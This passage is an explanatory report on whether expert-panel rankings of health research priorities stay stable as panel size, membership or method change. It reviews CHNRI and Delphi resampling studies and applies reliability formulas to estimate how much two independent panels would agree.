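# How stable expert rankings of research priorities are when panel size, membership or method changes

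## How panels rank research priorities, and what makes a ranking stable

Research priority setting means deciding which questions in a field should get money, staff and time ahead of others. People always set priorities, whether or not they intend to. Millum, Sandman and Pinxten (2024), in *Ethics and health research priority setting*, point out that a funder who claims only to back the best science still affects who is likely to benefit, since a study of cancer genetics is more likely to help cancer patients than people with pneumonia. They trace the modern debate to 1990, when the Commission on Health Research for Development reported that most illness fell on poor countries while most research money went to the problems of rich ones.

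Research priorities can be chosen openly by collecting candidate questions, having a panel of experts score them, and publishing the resulting ranking. Health researchers have done this many times, and conservation scientists and, more recently, people in AI safety have run their own exercises. The panel relies on expert opinion because nobody can measure a study's value before it is carried out. A funder who means to act on such a ranking therefore has reason to ask whether a larger panel, different people, or the same people with a different questionnaire would have put the same questions at the top.

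### A CHNRI exercise from start to finish

The most common formal procedure for ranking health research priorities is the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method. A review that Millum and colleagues cite covered 165 studies published between 2001 and 2014, of which 26% used CHNRI, 24% the Delphi method and 8% the James Lind Alliance method. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, counts more than 200 published CHNRI exercises, though he is not a neutral source because he led the method's development from 2005 with World Bank funding.

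The organisers first define the context, which *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) divides into the population of interest, the disease burden, the geographic limits, the time scale and the appetite for risky investments. They also choose criteria. The five standard criteria are whether researchers can answer the question ethically, whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention, whether anyone could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent at most, and whether it would reach the worst-off. Most organisers change these criteria, which the method allows.

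Majumdar, Keats and colleagues (2025), in *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*, followed the procedure closely for Afghanistan. An advisory board of eight picked five criteria from a list of 13. The team then searched the literature and found 303 people with at least three papers on health in Afghanistan. Of these, 96 sent in a total of 323 questions on all health topics. For the part on maternal, child and reproductive health and nutrition, the team merged duplicates and near-duplicates, with some help from ChatGPT, until 56 questions remained.

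All 303 researchers then received the list, in a random order for each person so that tired respondents would not always neglect the same questions. Respondents worked alone. For every question and every criterion, they answered yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or said they knew too little to judge, which counted as a blank. Eighty-one people responded and 59 of them finished. To get each question's research priority score, the organisers averaged the answers for each criterion, averaged the criteria, and multiplied by 100. The top-ranked question, on what care is available for small or premature babies born in health facilities, had criterion averages of 0.96, 0.91, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.89, for a score of 92. The lowest of the 56 questions scored 54.

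Unlike a zero, a blank doesn't count toward the average. This spares people from guessing, but each idea's average then comes from a slightly different set of scorers. If a generous scorer skips one idea, the ideas they do score gain a small advantage over it.

This exercise was fairly typical in size. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, reviewed the first 50 CHNRI exercises. On average, 48 people scored 86 ideas, after organisers had discarded or merged about half of those submitted. Outsiders such as patients or the public can also weight the criteria, though only 13 of the 50 exercises involved them.

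In a Delphi survey, by contrast, the panel answers more than once. The organisers collect ratings, usually with reasons, then send the same people an anonymous summary and ask them to rate again, one or more times. They may push for consensus or simply average the final ratings. Rudan objects that managers of the process and participants with strong opinions can sway everyone else, but he is criticising a version in which small groups hold discussions. An anonymous questionnaire keeps outspoken participants from dominating, though people still learn the majority view before they rate again.

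The James Lind Alliance brings together patients, carers and clinicians, and excludes industry and researchers who don't also belong to one of those groups. Its partnerships gather unanswered questions from surveys and existing reviews, which usually gives a long list of 60 to 70. A second survey cuts the list to 20 or 30. A workshop of 12 to 30 people then agrees on a ranked top ten through face-to-face discussion, whereas CHNRI scorers never learn what the others think.

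### What one scorer can do

A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take four ideas, one criterion and five scorers, and then replace scorer 5 with scorer 6.

| Idea | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Scorer 4 | Scorer 5 | Score, scorers 1–5 | Scorer 6 | Score, scorers 1–4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 1 | 90 |
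| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 1 | 80 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | blank | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Idea A has 4.5 points from five answers, so it scores 90. Idea D has one point from four answers, so it scores 25. With the new scorer, A falls from first place to third, although the other four people's answers are the same. D stays last because it was too far behind for one person's answers to change its rank.

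A scorer who switches from yes to no lowers an idea's score by 100 divided by the number of scorers, which is 20 points here and about 1.2 points on a panel of 81. In the Afghan exercise, the questions in second to tenth place all scored between 90.2 and 87.6. If all 81 people had answered the fifth-placed question, one person switching from yes to no on every criterion would have dropped it just below the tenth. The question that scored 54 would have stayed near the bottom whatever that person thought. A bigger panel reduces each member's influence, but a long list of good ideas also narrows the gaps between their scores, so a ranking can reliably separate good ideas from poor ones even when the order at the top is unstable.

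### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Analysts mostly use two measures. Top-20 overlap is the number of ideas that appear in the top 20 of both rankings. Rank correlation, in the version named after Spearman, compares the whole lists: take each idea's rank in one list minus its rank in the other, square these differences, add them up, and compute

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

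where n is the number of ideas. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and exactly reversed orders give −1. In the toy case the rank differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the squares add up to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Rank correlation and overlap in the top choices can give opposite results. Suppose one panel ranks ten ideas in the order A B C D E F G H I J and another ranks them C D A B E F G H I J. The rank correlation is 0.90, which most people would call excellent, but a funder with money for two projects would pick A and B from the first list and C and D from the second, with no overlap. If the second panel had instead ranked them A B J I H G F E D C, the correlation would be −0.02, but the funder would make the same two grants from either list.

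A high correlation over a long list may largely reflect agreement about ideas that nobody would have funded anyway. Overlap between top-20 lists has the opposite fault, because it counts an idea that slips from 20th to 21st as lost, just like one that falls to last place.

Overlap between two panels' top-20 lists also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used an exercise on newborn health in which 91 experts had scored 205 ideas. If two panels ranked those ideas at random, each idea in one top 20 would have a 20 in 205 chance of being in the other, so the lists would share about 2 ideas on average (20 × 20 / 205). The expected overlap is larger when there are fewer items to rank. It is about 7 for the 56 Afghan questions and more than 11 for a list of 35. An overlap of 12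 out of 20 is therefore strong evidence of agreement in the newborn exercise but almost no evidence of it in an exercise with 35 questions. The expected rank correlation between two random rankings is zero, however many items are ranked.

### Stability, agreement and accuracy

CHNRI reports usually give the average expert agreement beside each score. Morof, Kerber and colleagues (2014), in *Neonatal survival in complex humanitarian emergencies*, had 28 experts judge 35 questions on 12 points each. For each question, they took the share of scorers who gave the most common answer on each point, then averaged the 12 shares. The averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.67. Majumdar and colleagues found values of 0.77 to 0.85 among their top 20 questions and as low as 0.40 further down the ranking.

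The agreement statistic does not measure whether a ranking would hold up with another panel. It partly repeats the score, because an idea can reach 90 out of 100 only if nearly everyone says yes. It also ignores how the minority voted, so a panel that splits 60% yes and 40% no gets the same 0.60 as one that splits 60% yes, 20% no and 20% undecided. Rudan describes a newer version based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. This version takes every answer into account and would give these two panels about 0.51 and 0.39.

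Even the better statistic measures how much individual scorers agree, whereas stability concerns their average score. If the pool of qualified scorers splits exactly in half between yes and no on an idea, agreement is about as low as it can be. Yet the average of 400 randomly chosen scorers will usually fall within five points of 50, and a second panel of 400 will give a similar result. With 25 scorers, the same margin is 20 points. In the Afghan exercise, by contrast, agreement on the top questions was high, but their order was still fragile because so many had nearly the same approval. Stability depends on the spread of opinion on each idea, the number of scorers and the size of the gaps between ideas. Statisticians have a formula for panel reliability that combines all three.

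Accuracy is a separate matter, and for research priorities almost nobody can check it. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) explain that funders seldom pay for the lowest-ranked ideas, so nobody finds out what those would have produced. They instead tested groups on factual questions, with 122 to 175 medical students per experiment. On ten questions from the students' first-year curriculum, the group's median answers were more accurate overall than those of about four students in five, which is decent support for asking a group. But when asked how many letters the human genome contains, the same students gave a median of about 23.5 million, while the answer is about three billion. More students from the same course would have made that median steadier, but there is no reason to expect that it would have moved towards the truth.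 Errors that most of the pool shares do not cancel out, so even a perfectly reproducible ranking can have such an error at the top of the list.

It is easier to study whether funders and researchers took up a list's priorities. Rudan reports a follow-up of the top 20 newborn priorities from 2014, which found high uptake for eight of them, moderate for eleven and low for one. This is some evidence that the priorities were relevant, but little evidence that they were the right 20, since the follow-up didn't include any lower-ranked priorities.

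### Why two panels might disagree

Two rankings of the same ideas can differ for three reasons. The panels may have been small, so that chance put an enthusiast for idea A on one and a sceptic on the other. Their members may have come from different groups, such as academics and aid workers, who would disagree however many of each took part. Or the organisers may have used different procedures. In their review of 50 exercises, Rudan and colleagues noticed that most gave research ten years to show results. They think it very likely that a horizon of 20 or 30 years, for a less devastating health problem, would have favoured more basic science.

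The distinction matters because adding scorers reduces only the variation caused by chance in who is selected. A panel of 500 people from one professional network will give a stable ranking of that network's priorities, and a criterion that favours quick results will do so at any panel size. In practice, these causes occur together, because two real panels usually differ in size, membership and instructions.

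People who run and study these exercises disagree about whether to worry most about panel size, membership or method. Some think a few dozen scorers are enough, as Yoshida and colleagues concluded when the newborn ranking changed little beyond 45 to 55 scorers. Others think membership matters more than size, because parts of a field differ in ways that adding scorers cannot average out. Still others think the method shapes the list, so that the same experts would produce a different one under other criteria, another scale or more discussion. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, offer a version of this last view, hypothesizing that different scoring techniques applied to the same decision should produce systematically different rankings. This hypothesis still needs testing.

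## The view that a few dozen scorers are enough

Organisers have practical reasons to hope that a few dozen scorers are enough. Scoring 205 ideas on five criteria takes 1,025 judgements per person, and the people qualified to make them are usually busy. Yoshida and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of experts, out of a much larger global pool, whose collective opinion another exercise could replicate.

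Defenders of this view claim that a group's average settles quickly, which simple arithmetic supports. When the pool splits evenly between yes and no, the usual margin of error on a panel's average is about 26 points either way with 15 scorers, 13 with 55 and 11 with 90. The first 40 extra scorers halve the error, while the next 35 reduce it by only about three more points. At some point, organisers would do better to put their effort into something other than adding scorers.

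The remaining errors should also be fairly minor. If another panel would have ranked the 24th idea 17th, the ideas in those two places probably had nearly the same support, and a funder who backs the wrong one loses little in the scorers' own judgment. A hopeless idea could come first only if many scorers erred in the same direction by chance, which becomes very unlikely well before a panel reaches 50.

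A critic may object that the few dozen people who respond are unrepresentative. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19*, a CHNRI exercise for low- and middle-income countries, addresses this objection. Its 52 scorers all came from one professional society with hundreds of members. The paper argues that they didn't need to represent the society, which was itself small and self-selected, as long as they represented global health researchers as a whole. This is the right standard, but it's harder to meet than representing the society, and a panel of 500 can fail to meet it as easily as a panel of 52.

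### Resampling the newborn health ranking

Most of the evidence for the view comes from the newborn health exercise, in which 91 experts judged 205 ideas on the five standard CHNRI criteria. Yoshida and colleagues used bootstrapping (resampling with replacement) to imitate smaller panels. To build a panel of 15, the computer picked one of the 91 scorers at random, copied that person's answers, put the person back in the pool and repeated this until it had 15 sets of answers. Some people therefore appeared more than once and many not at all. The researchers then calculated the research priority scores for each simulated panel and compared its ranking with the one from all 91 scorers. They did this 1,000 times for each panel size, from 15 to 90.

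Panels of 15 scorers shared a median of 12 of their top 20 ideas with the full panel's top 20. The median was 14 with 50 scorers, 15 with 55 and 16 with 90. The middle half of the panels of 55 shared between 14 and 16 ideas. For the whole list of 205 ideas, the median rank correlation with the full panel reached 0.95 at 45 scorers, and the middle half of those panels fell between 0.94 and 0.96.

Small panels did well. Even 15 people recovered 12 of the top 20, when chance alone would give about two. The researchers conclude that collective opinion settles surprisingly quickly, and that scorers beyond the first 45 to 55 are unlikely to change the results much. This conclusion was also convenient for existing practice, since the first 50 CHNRI exercises had 48 scorers on average, by Rudan's count. Rudan led the method's development and is one of the paper's three authors.

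The figure of 45 to 55 depends on two thresholds, both of which Yoshida and colleagues describe as stringent. They counted a ranking as stable if at least 15 of its top 20 ideas matched, a number they say they chose arbitrarily. For the full list, they required a median rank correlation of 0.95.

A funder might not find 15 out of 20 stringent, because a quarter of the grants would go to different ideas. If the researchers had required 14 matches, 50 scorers would have been enough, but if they had required 17, no panel size they tested would have reached it, since the median was still 16 at 90 scorers. They are inconsistent about this themselves, at one point describing the results at 50 scorers as relatively stable although the median there is 14, below their own threshold.

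The word "saturation" may add to the confusion. Yoshida and colleagues borrow it from interview research, where it means the point at which further interviews bring up no new ideas, often after 15 to 30 people. An average has no such point, because every new scorer still moves it a little, so somebody has to decide which changes are too small to matter.

The paper also contains two slips. The trivial one is that the researchers print the overlap of 16 out of 20 as 85%, when it is 80%. The other affects what the results mean, because they define saturation in one passage by comparing a smaller panel with the full panel of 91, and in another by comparing two smaller panels with each other. Their reported results compare smaller panels with the full panel, but a funder who wants to know whether a second exercise would agree with the first needs a comparison between two smaller panels. That agreement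 is always lower because both panels then contain chance errors. If two panels' scores each correlate at 0.95 with the full panel's, and their errors are independent, they will correlate with each other at only about 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95).

Yoshida and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They had a single data set, in which scorers from richer and poorer countries seemed to disagree more than chance would explain. They could not tell how much it mattered that some invited experts never replied. They also did not know whether the number of ideas, their content or the diversity of the scorers most influenced how quickly the ranking settled. They proposed repeating the analysis on several exercises, with the same number of ideas and the same number of experts in each.

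### Larger panels, and a different measure

The best evidence from outside the CHNRI method concerns Delphi surveys. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) used three surveys with much larger panels. Two contributed to checklists for reporting clinical trials, one for trials that rely on surrogate outcomes (such as blood pressure as a stand-in for strokes) and the other for trials of social and psychological interventions. The third produced a core outcome set for burn care, a list of results that every trial in the field should measure. After the researchers removed people who had skipped items or had no opinion on some, the surveys had 175, 333 and 553 participants.

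The researchers used only the first round of each survey, in which participants rated each item on a nine- or ten-point scale before seeing the group's answers. These ratings were therefore independent, like those in a CHNRI exercise. The researchers drew 1,000 artificial panels at each size from 20 to 500, again with replacement. For each panel, they found the median rating of every item and counted how many medians exactly matched those in the full survey. The table gives the typical share that matched.

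| Panel size | Surrogate outcomes (175 people, 22 items) | Social and psychological trials (333 people, 77 items) | Burn care (553 people, 88 items) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| 40 | 77% | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| 60 | 82% | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 160 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| 200 | 91% | 88% | 91% | 90% |

(The researchers' text gives the first average as 68%.) They defined high replicability as 80% or more. The average passed that mark at 60 participants, and the survey that needed the most participants passed it at 80. They therefore recommend 60 to 80 participants for a survey with several kinds of stakeholder. For each separate group, such as patients or clinicians, they suggest 20 to 30 people may be enough.

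The advice for separate groups is based on a lower standard. Panels of 20 to 30 people, each drawn from a single group, reproduced only 64% to 77% of the medians, which the researchers class as moderate. They accept this because they expect the groups to agree on most items. That may well be true of burn care, but an organiser who recruits several groups because they might disagree can't assume it.

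The flattening curve looks very much like the one from the newborn health data. Manyara and colleagues compare the two directly, noting that they needed 60 to 80 participants to reach 80%, while the CHNRI analysis needed 85. But the two percentages measure different things. In the CHNRI analysis, 80% means 16 of the top 20 ideas, chosen from 205. In the Delphi study, it means that four in five items kept exactly the same median, regardless of their rank.

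The share of matching medians does not determine the rank correlation, because the first measures the level of each rating and the second measures only the order. For example, five items might have medians of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 in the full survey. If a smaller panel gives them 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, none of the medians match, but the order is identical and the rank correlation is 1. If another panel gives them 5, 8, 7, 6 and 9, three of the five medians match, which counts as moderate replicability, but the best and worst items have changed places and the rank correlation is −0.6. Real panels would rarely do this badly.

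Exact matching can also be too harsh or too lenient. An item whose typical rating lies on the border between 7 and 8 will flip between them even in large panels, and each flip counts as a failure although the difference is negligible. But if most items have a median of either 7 or 8, a panel would reproduce many of them by luck. The chance level is therefore likely to be well above the 2 in 20 of the newborn exercise. Medians this close together also wouldn't produce a usable ranking for someone who has to pick 20 projects.

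Delphi organisers often need to decide whether to include each item more than they need to rank the items. A common rule is to include an item if at least 70% of participants rate it as critical and fewer than 15% as unimportant. Manyara and colleagues found that the typical share of items reaching consensus hardly changed with panel size, at about 69% with 20 participants and 68% with 500, though it varied more among small panels. This helps organisers plan the length of a checklist but doesn't show that its contents would be stable, since two panels could each agree on 15 items out of 22 without agreeing on the same 15.

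### The panel of 23

The smallest panel that people regularly cite as sufficient had 23 members. In *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) asked experts from 18 American states to rate 54 items for a patient safety tool on a scale from 1 (unimportant) to 4 (very important). All 23 knew the Baldrige criteria, an American framework for judging how well an organisation is run. Only about 100 people in the country met the entry requirements, so the researchers had good reason to ask whether a small panel would be enough.

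Akins and colleagues resampled the first-round answers with replacement, 1,000 times and then 2,000 times, and treated the results as larger samples of experts. The averages hardly changed. The first item averaged 3.64 among the 23 real experts and in both expanded samples, while its standard deviation fell from 0.568 to about 0.116. They concluded that 23 similarly trained experts give stable results.

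This conclusion does not follow. The computer drew every sample from the same 23 people, so the averages were bound to centre on what those 23 already thought, and a panel of five would have passed the test just as well. If all 23 had overrated an item because they had taken the same training course, its average score would have been too high in every artificial sample.

The drop in the standard deviation doesn't show growing agreement either. The 1,000 and 2,000 were the numbers of times Akins and colleagues redrew 23 answers and averaged them. Averages of 23 answers vary less than single answers, by a factor of the square root of 23. Dividing 0.568 by that factor gives 0.118, almost exactly the figure in the expanded samples. Akins and colleagues had therefore calculated the ordinary margin of error of a 23-person panel. Yoshida and colleagues read the expanded samples as panels of 1,000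 and 2,000 people, but they also objected that inflating a small panel can't show how large ones behave. In their own study they drew panels smaller than the original.

The 95% confidence interval for the top-ranked item was 3.39 to 3.88, and 19 other items had averages within that range. So the 23 experts could tell the most important items from the least important (the lowest average was 2.53), but they could not reliably rank the top third of the list.

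A better argument for panels like this one is that they can include a sizeable share of a small pool. If the pool contains only 100 people and 23 take part, the panel includes nearly a quarter of the opinions it is meant to represent. Had the organisers chosen the 23 at random, the margin of error would have been about 12% smaller than for a panel of the same size from a very large pool. This modest gain would not apply in full here, because the organisers recruited through lists, contacts and referrals until 23 people had agreed.

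### Why trust a group at all?

The evidence so far concerns whether a small panel gives the same answer as a larger one. Defenders of the view also need a reason to care about the larger panel's answer, and for this they cite research on the wisdom of crowds. One of their examples is the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where the studio audience was right about 91% of the time and the friend the contestant telephoned about 65%. The comparison is loose because the audience and the friend faced different questions.

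Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues sought stronger evidence for this in experiments with medical students, published as a companion to the newborn analysis. On questions about the first-year curriculum, the group's median beat about four students in five. The researchers also asked ten questions on general knowledge and ten on astronomy, which the students had no reason to know. They scored each answer by dividing the larger of the answer and the truth by the smaller, so that guessing five times too high counted the same as guessing five times too low, and added up the scores for the ten questions in each set. By this measure, the group's median ranked in the top 12% of students on general knowledge and in the top 7% on astronomy.

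The group did best, relative to its members, on the subject they knew least about, which seems odd, but the researchers explain it mathematically. On any one question, half of the students are on each side of the median, and everyone on the side away from the truth has done at least as badly as the median. The median can therefore never fall into the worse half of the class. A student who is guessing falls into that half about half the time and occasionally makes an enormous mistake, so over ten questions the median is more accurate overall than nearly every student. It can still be very wrong. The students' median for the distance to the star Sirius was 6,900 light years, and the right answer is about nine.

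When the researchers used the mean instead of the median, the group fell to the 76th percentile on medicine and the 96th on astronomy, where the 100th is the worst. A few extreme answers distorted the means. For example, the mean answer for the number of human genes was over a billion, while the true figure is about 23,000. CHNRI scores are also means, but they don't have this problem because scorers can only enter values from 0 to 1.

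In an experiment that copied the CHNRI answer format, researchers asked 122 students which celebrity was older in each of 20 pairs. When everyone had to choose, the majority was right on 18 pairs, and eight students got 19 right. When students could also answer "not sure" for half a point or leave a blank, the group was right on 19 pairs and the best individuals on 17. The group's improvement came from a single pair, Dustin Hoffman and Robert De Niro, on which its score rose from 44% to 52%, and the researchers accept that this could be chance.

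These experiments support asking a group instead of one person, at least on questions where most members know something. They don't support any particular panel size, because the researchers always used the whole class and never checked how well 20 or 50 students would have done. The researchers do suggest that a small, carefully selected group might beat a large one, and they see this as a justification for early CHNRI exercises with only 10 to 15 leading experts. They also cite other research in which groups of as few as five top performers did as well as larger ones. But selecting top performers requires evidence of how well people have performed. Teachers can get this from an exam, but hardly anyone has a track record of predicting which research ideas will succeed.

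The step from facts to opinions about future research is even shakier. In the newborn paper, Yoshida and colleagues argue that opinion partly rests on knowledge, so whatever makes groups good at facts should make them good at judging ideas, and they consider the matter largely settled. In the companion paper, published that month with two other colleagues, they write more cautiously that nobody has yet shown that an expert group's collective opinion is more useful than its members' individual opinions. The evidence better supports the cautious version. Celebrities' ages are public, and most people have picked up some hint of them, but experts judging whether an intervention that doesn't exist yet would work in rural clinics may all be missing the same information.

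### From findings to rules of thumb

People who now cite these studies mostly want a number to justify their sample size, and they tend to drop the qualifications. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024) had 42 scorers for 163 ideas. They write that expert opinion converges considerably once there are 40 or more scorers, and that this ensures stable and replicable rankings. They support this with the newborn analysis, where the range was 45 to 55. In those data, a panel of 42 would typically have shared no more than about 14 of its top 20 ideas with the full panel, which falls short of the researchers' own threshold. Rudan and Yoshida both co-wrote the pandemic paper, so the discrepancy can't be attributed to outsiders misreading a technical result.

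The finding about 23 experts has been applied more widely, with weaker justification. *Evaluation of interventions for informed consent for randomised controlled trials (ELICIT)* (Gillies, Entwistle and colleagues, 2015), a plan for a Delphi survey, cites Akins and colleagues as emerging evidence that panels of around 20 can give stable results. It sets a minimum of 20 people for each stakeholder group, and plans to invite at least 80 per group because many were expected to drop out between rounds. It calls this approach pragmatic, and the minimum is stricter than the 10 used in an earlier study. But the groups included patients, who lack the shared training on which Akins and colleagues based their claim. *Prioritising and ranking methodological uncertainties in the design, conduct, and analysis*, a Delphi survey about trials for people with several long-term conditions, repeats the condition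 about similar training. It aims for at least 30 participants with as wide a range of expertise as possible, which is sensible but doesn't meet that condition.

Study planners are now using the newer figures from Manyara and colleagues in the same way. *Establishing a core outcome set for use in trials*, on severe asthma attacks in children, takes 80 completed surveys as the number that gives more than 80% replicability, and works backwards from it to a target of about 180 recruits. *The COMBAT Project*, on surgery for children's brain tumours, cites both the 60 to 80 and the 20 to 30 per group, and aims to finish with 80 professionals and 80 patients or carers. It adds that there is no minimum and that the study may go ahead with fewer. In both cases the number has encouraged organisers to recruit more people than many Delphi surveys do, so the rule may do some good even if the basis for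 it is weak.

A minimum panel size would be a useful rule if it were the same from one exercise to the next. Yoshida, who led the original analysis, tried to generalise its figure of 45 to 55 in a doctoral thesis (2019) by looking for the minimum in different CHNRI exercises. The results varied so much that Yoshida made no recommendation. Five years later, Song and colleagues were still citing the 2016 result. Nobody else seems to have published a replication on other CHNRI data by 2026.

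The failure isn't surprising, since stability also depends on the gaps between ideas' scores, which differ from one exercise to the next. Organisers can check these gaps in their own data. Song and colleagues, who also cited the rule, calculated a 95% confidence interval for every idea. Their top idea, on scaling up the production of vaccines and medicines in poorer countries, scored 86.0, with an interval from 80.5 to 90.0. The idea in 20th place scored 74.7, and its interval reached 80.6, just overlapping the top idea's. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two ideas are tied, especially when the same people scored both. But with 42 scorers, two more than the rule requires, the order within the top 20 was still largely uncertain.

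## What resampling a single panel can and cannot show

A simple model of how people rate ideas explains why a small panel can do surprisingly well and why no single panel size suits every exercise. It also estimates how well two independent panels would agree, which Yoshida and colleagues did not measure.

### Three parts of a rating

Suppose that every rating is a sum:

rating = the idea's shared value + the scorer's leniency + noise.

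An idea's shared value is the average rating the whole pool would give it. Leniency is a scorer's tendency to rate everything high or low. Noise is everything else that affects the rating, such as a misread question or a special enthusiasm for one idea. Noise need not be a mistake, since the scorer may know something the others don't.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) fitted this model to about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference whose programme they had chaired. Reviewers rated papers on a ten-point scale. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 1.28 for shared value, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for noise. With leniency removed, about half of the variation in a typical reviewer's scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

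In a CHNRI exercise, leniency has no effect on the ranking if everyone scores every idea. A harsh scorer who takes 20 points off every idea on a panel of ten lowers every average by two points, so the order stays the same. At a conference, each reviewer sees only some of the papers, so a paper can rank lower because it drew harsh reviewers, unless the organisers estimate and correct for each reviewer's leniency. *Intraclass correlations*, a 1979 guide to measuring agreement among judges, explains how to choose among six forms of reliability based on the statistical model and the intended use. For a ranking in which everyone scores everything, the right form leaves out differences in leniency.

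Blank answers partly bring the problem back. In the newborn exercise, the median idea scored 57 among the 53 scorers from high-income countries and 72 among the 38 from low- and middle-income countries. If half of the scorers from high-income countries left an idea blank, its average would rise by about two and a half points, even though no one had rated it higher. Yoshida, Martines and colleagues (2016), in *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, reported a score of 79 for the idea in 10th place and 77 for the one in 26th, so a rise of two and a half points can change an idea's rank considerably.

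### From one scorer to a panel

Let V be the variance of the ideas' shared values and N the variance of the noise. Single-scorer reliability is

r = V / (V + N).

Averaging over k scorers leaves V unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by k, as long as one scorer's noise is unrelated to another's. Panel reliability is therefore

R = V / (V + N/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

The right-hand version is the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is 0.2, two independent panels from the same pool would correlate at 0.5 with 4 scorers each, 0.8 with 16, 0.9 with 36 and 0.95 with 76. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 takes 12 more scorers per panel, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 takes 40 more.

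A panel correlates more strongly with the average of a large pool than with another panel of the same size, because the pool's average contains almost no noise. If two panels correlate at R, each correlates with the pool's average at the square root of R. Two panels of 16 that correlate at 0.80 with each other would each correlate at 0.89 with the pool's average.

### What the newborn ranking implies

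Yoshida and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.95 between panels of 45 and the full panel. They did not convert this figure into a reliability, so the calculations here are not theirs. If the full panel were the whole pool, R would be 0.95 squared, or about 0.90, and solving the formula for r would give 0.17. But the averages of 91 people contain some noise, which resampling treats as real differences between ideas. Allowing for this noise lowers r to about 0.16.

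The ratings of two randomly chosen scorers in the newborn exercise would therefore have an expected correlation of only 0.16. The variances above give 0.50 for two NeurIPS reviewers. The newborn panel was reliable mainly because it averaged so many people's ratings. Two independent panels would correlate at about 0.74 with 15 scorers each and 0.90 with 45. They would need almost 100 scorers each to reach 0.95, about twice the size of a typical CHNRI panel.

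The published confidence intervals offer a rough check on r. The middle half of the 205 ideas scored between 54 and 71. If the scores were roughly normal (bell-shaped), an r of 0.16 would imply a margin of error of about six points either way for a panel of 91. Yoshida and colleagues' intervals for ideas between 10th and 50th place extend about five to eight points either way. They should be slightly wider than the margin implied by r because they include differences in leniency.

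The same model gives an expected top-20 overlap if shared values and noise are both normally distributed.

| Scorers per panel | Overlap with the full panel, observed | Overlap with the full panel, from the model | Overlap between two independent panels, from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| 55 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| 90 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

The model overestimates the overlap by about one idea wherever it can be checked against an observation, so 13 shared ideas out of 20 may be a better estimate for two independent panels of 55. A funder who repeated the exercise with a new panel of 55 from the same pool should expect about seven of the 20 grants to go to different ideas.

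The model has no saturation point. The number of ideas on which two top-20 lists differ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of scorers, so halving it takes four times as many people. Two panels of 55 would share about 14 ideas, two panels of 220 about 17 and two panels of 500 about 18. Few organisers could recruit enough people to see the improvement, and the curve looks flat over the panel sizes they can manage. Using the median makes it look flatter still. Each simulated panel shares a whole number of ideas with the full panel, so the median can stay at 15 over a range of panel sizes while the average overlap keeps rising.

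The Delphi surveys show the same pattern. Manyara and colleagues found that, on average, 33% of medians failed to match with 20 participants, 16% with 80 and 10% with 200. Starting from the 33%, the square-root rule gives about the same percentages for 80 and 200 participants, although they write that replicability stabilised after 80.

These calculations rest on several simplifications:

- They treat Spearman's rank correlation as if it were the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between scores, to which the formula applies. For normally distributed scores the rank version is slightly lower, and correcting for this would raise r to about 0.18.
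- They ignore blanks, so a panel of 55 may have given fewer than 55 answers on some ideas.
- They assume equal noise for every idea. CHNRI answers only run from 0 to 1, so an idea that nearly everyone approves of must have less noise. The top newborn idea had an interval six points wide, and the idea in 50th place had one of 13 points.
- They assume that each scorer's noise is independent, which may not be true of people who trained together.

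The last of these could make the results much too optimistic. In the NeurIPS experiment, two real committees agreed less than the formula predicts.

### Why the cut-off is the least certain part of the list

The top-ranked idea in the newborn exercise scored 90, the 10th scored 79, the 26th scored 77 and the 50th scored 72. Scores fell 11 points over the first ten places but only seven over the next 40, so a funder who draws the line at 20th place is separating ideas with nearly the same score.

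With an r of 0.16, the typical chance error (standard error) in one idea's score would be just under four points for a panel of 55. If the cut-off stayed fixed, an idea whose true score was one point above it would miss the top 20 about 40% of the time. An idea five points above would miss about 9% of the time, and one 12 points above less than once in a thousand panels. Two panels will therefore agree on a few leading ideas and disagree about many of those near the cut-off, even if their members are equally competent.

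Two panels of 45 would correlate at 0.90 over all 205 ideas. Under the normal model, the correlation falls to about 0.67 among the 50 ideas with the highest true scores, because the real differences between those ideas are much smaller while the noise is just as large.

This also helps to explain why Yoshida, in the later doctoral thesis, could not find one minimum panel size for all CHNRI exercises. Single-scorer reliability depends on the list as well as on the scorers. Screening out weak ideas before scoring saves scorers time, but the remaining ideas are harder to tell apart. If the organisers had kept only the best 50 newborn ideas, r would have fallen from 0.16 to about 0.04, and they would have needed almost 200 scorers, rather than about 45, to reach a panel reliability of 0.90.

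### When the ordinary bootstrap misleads

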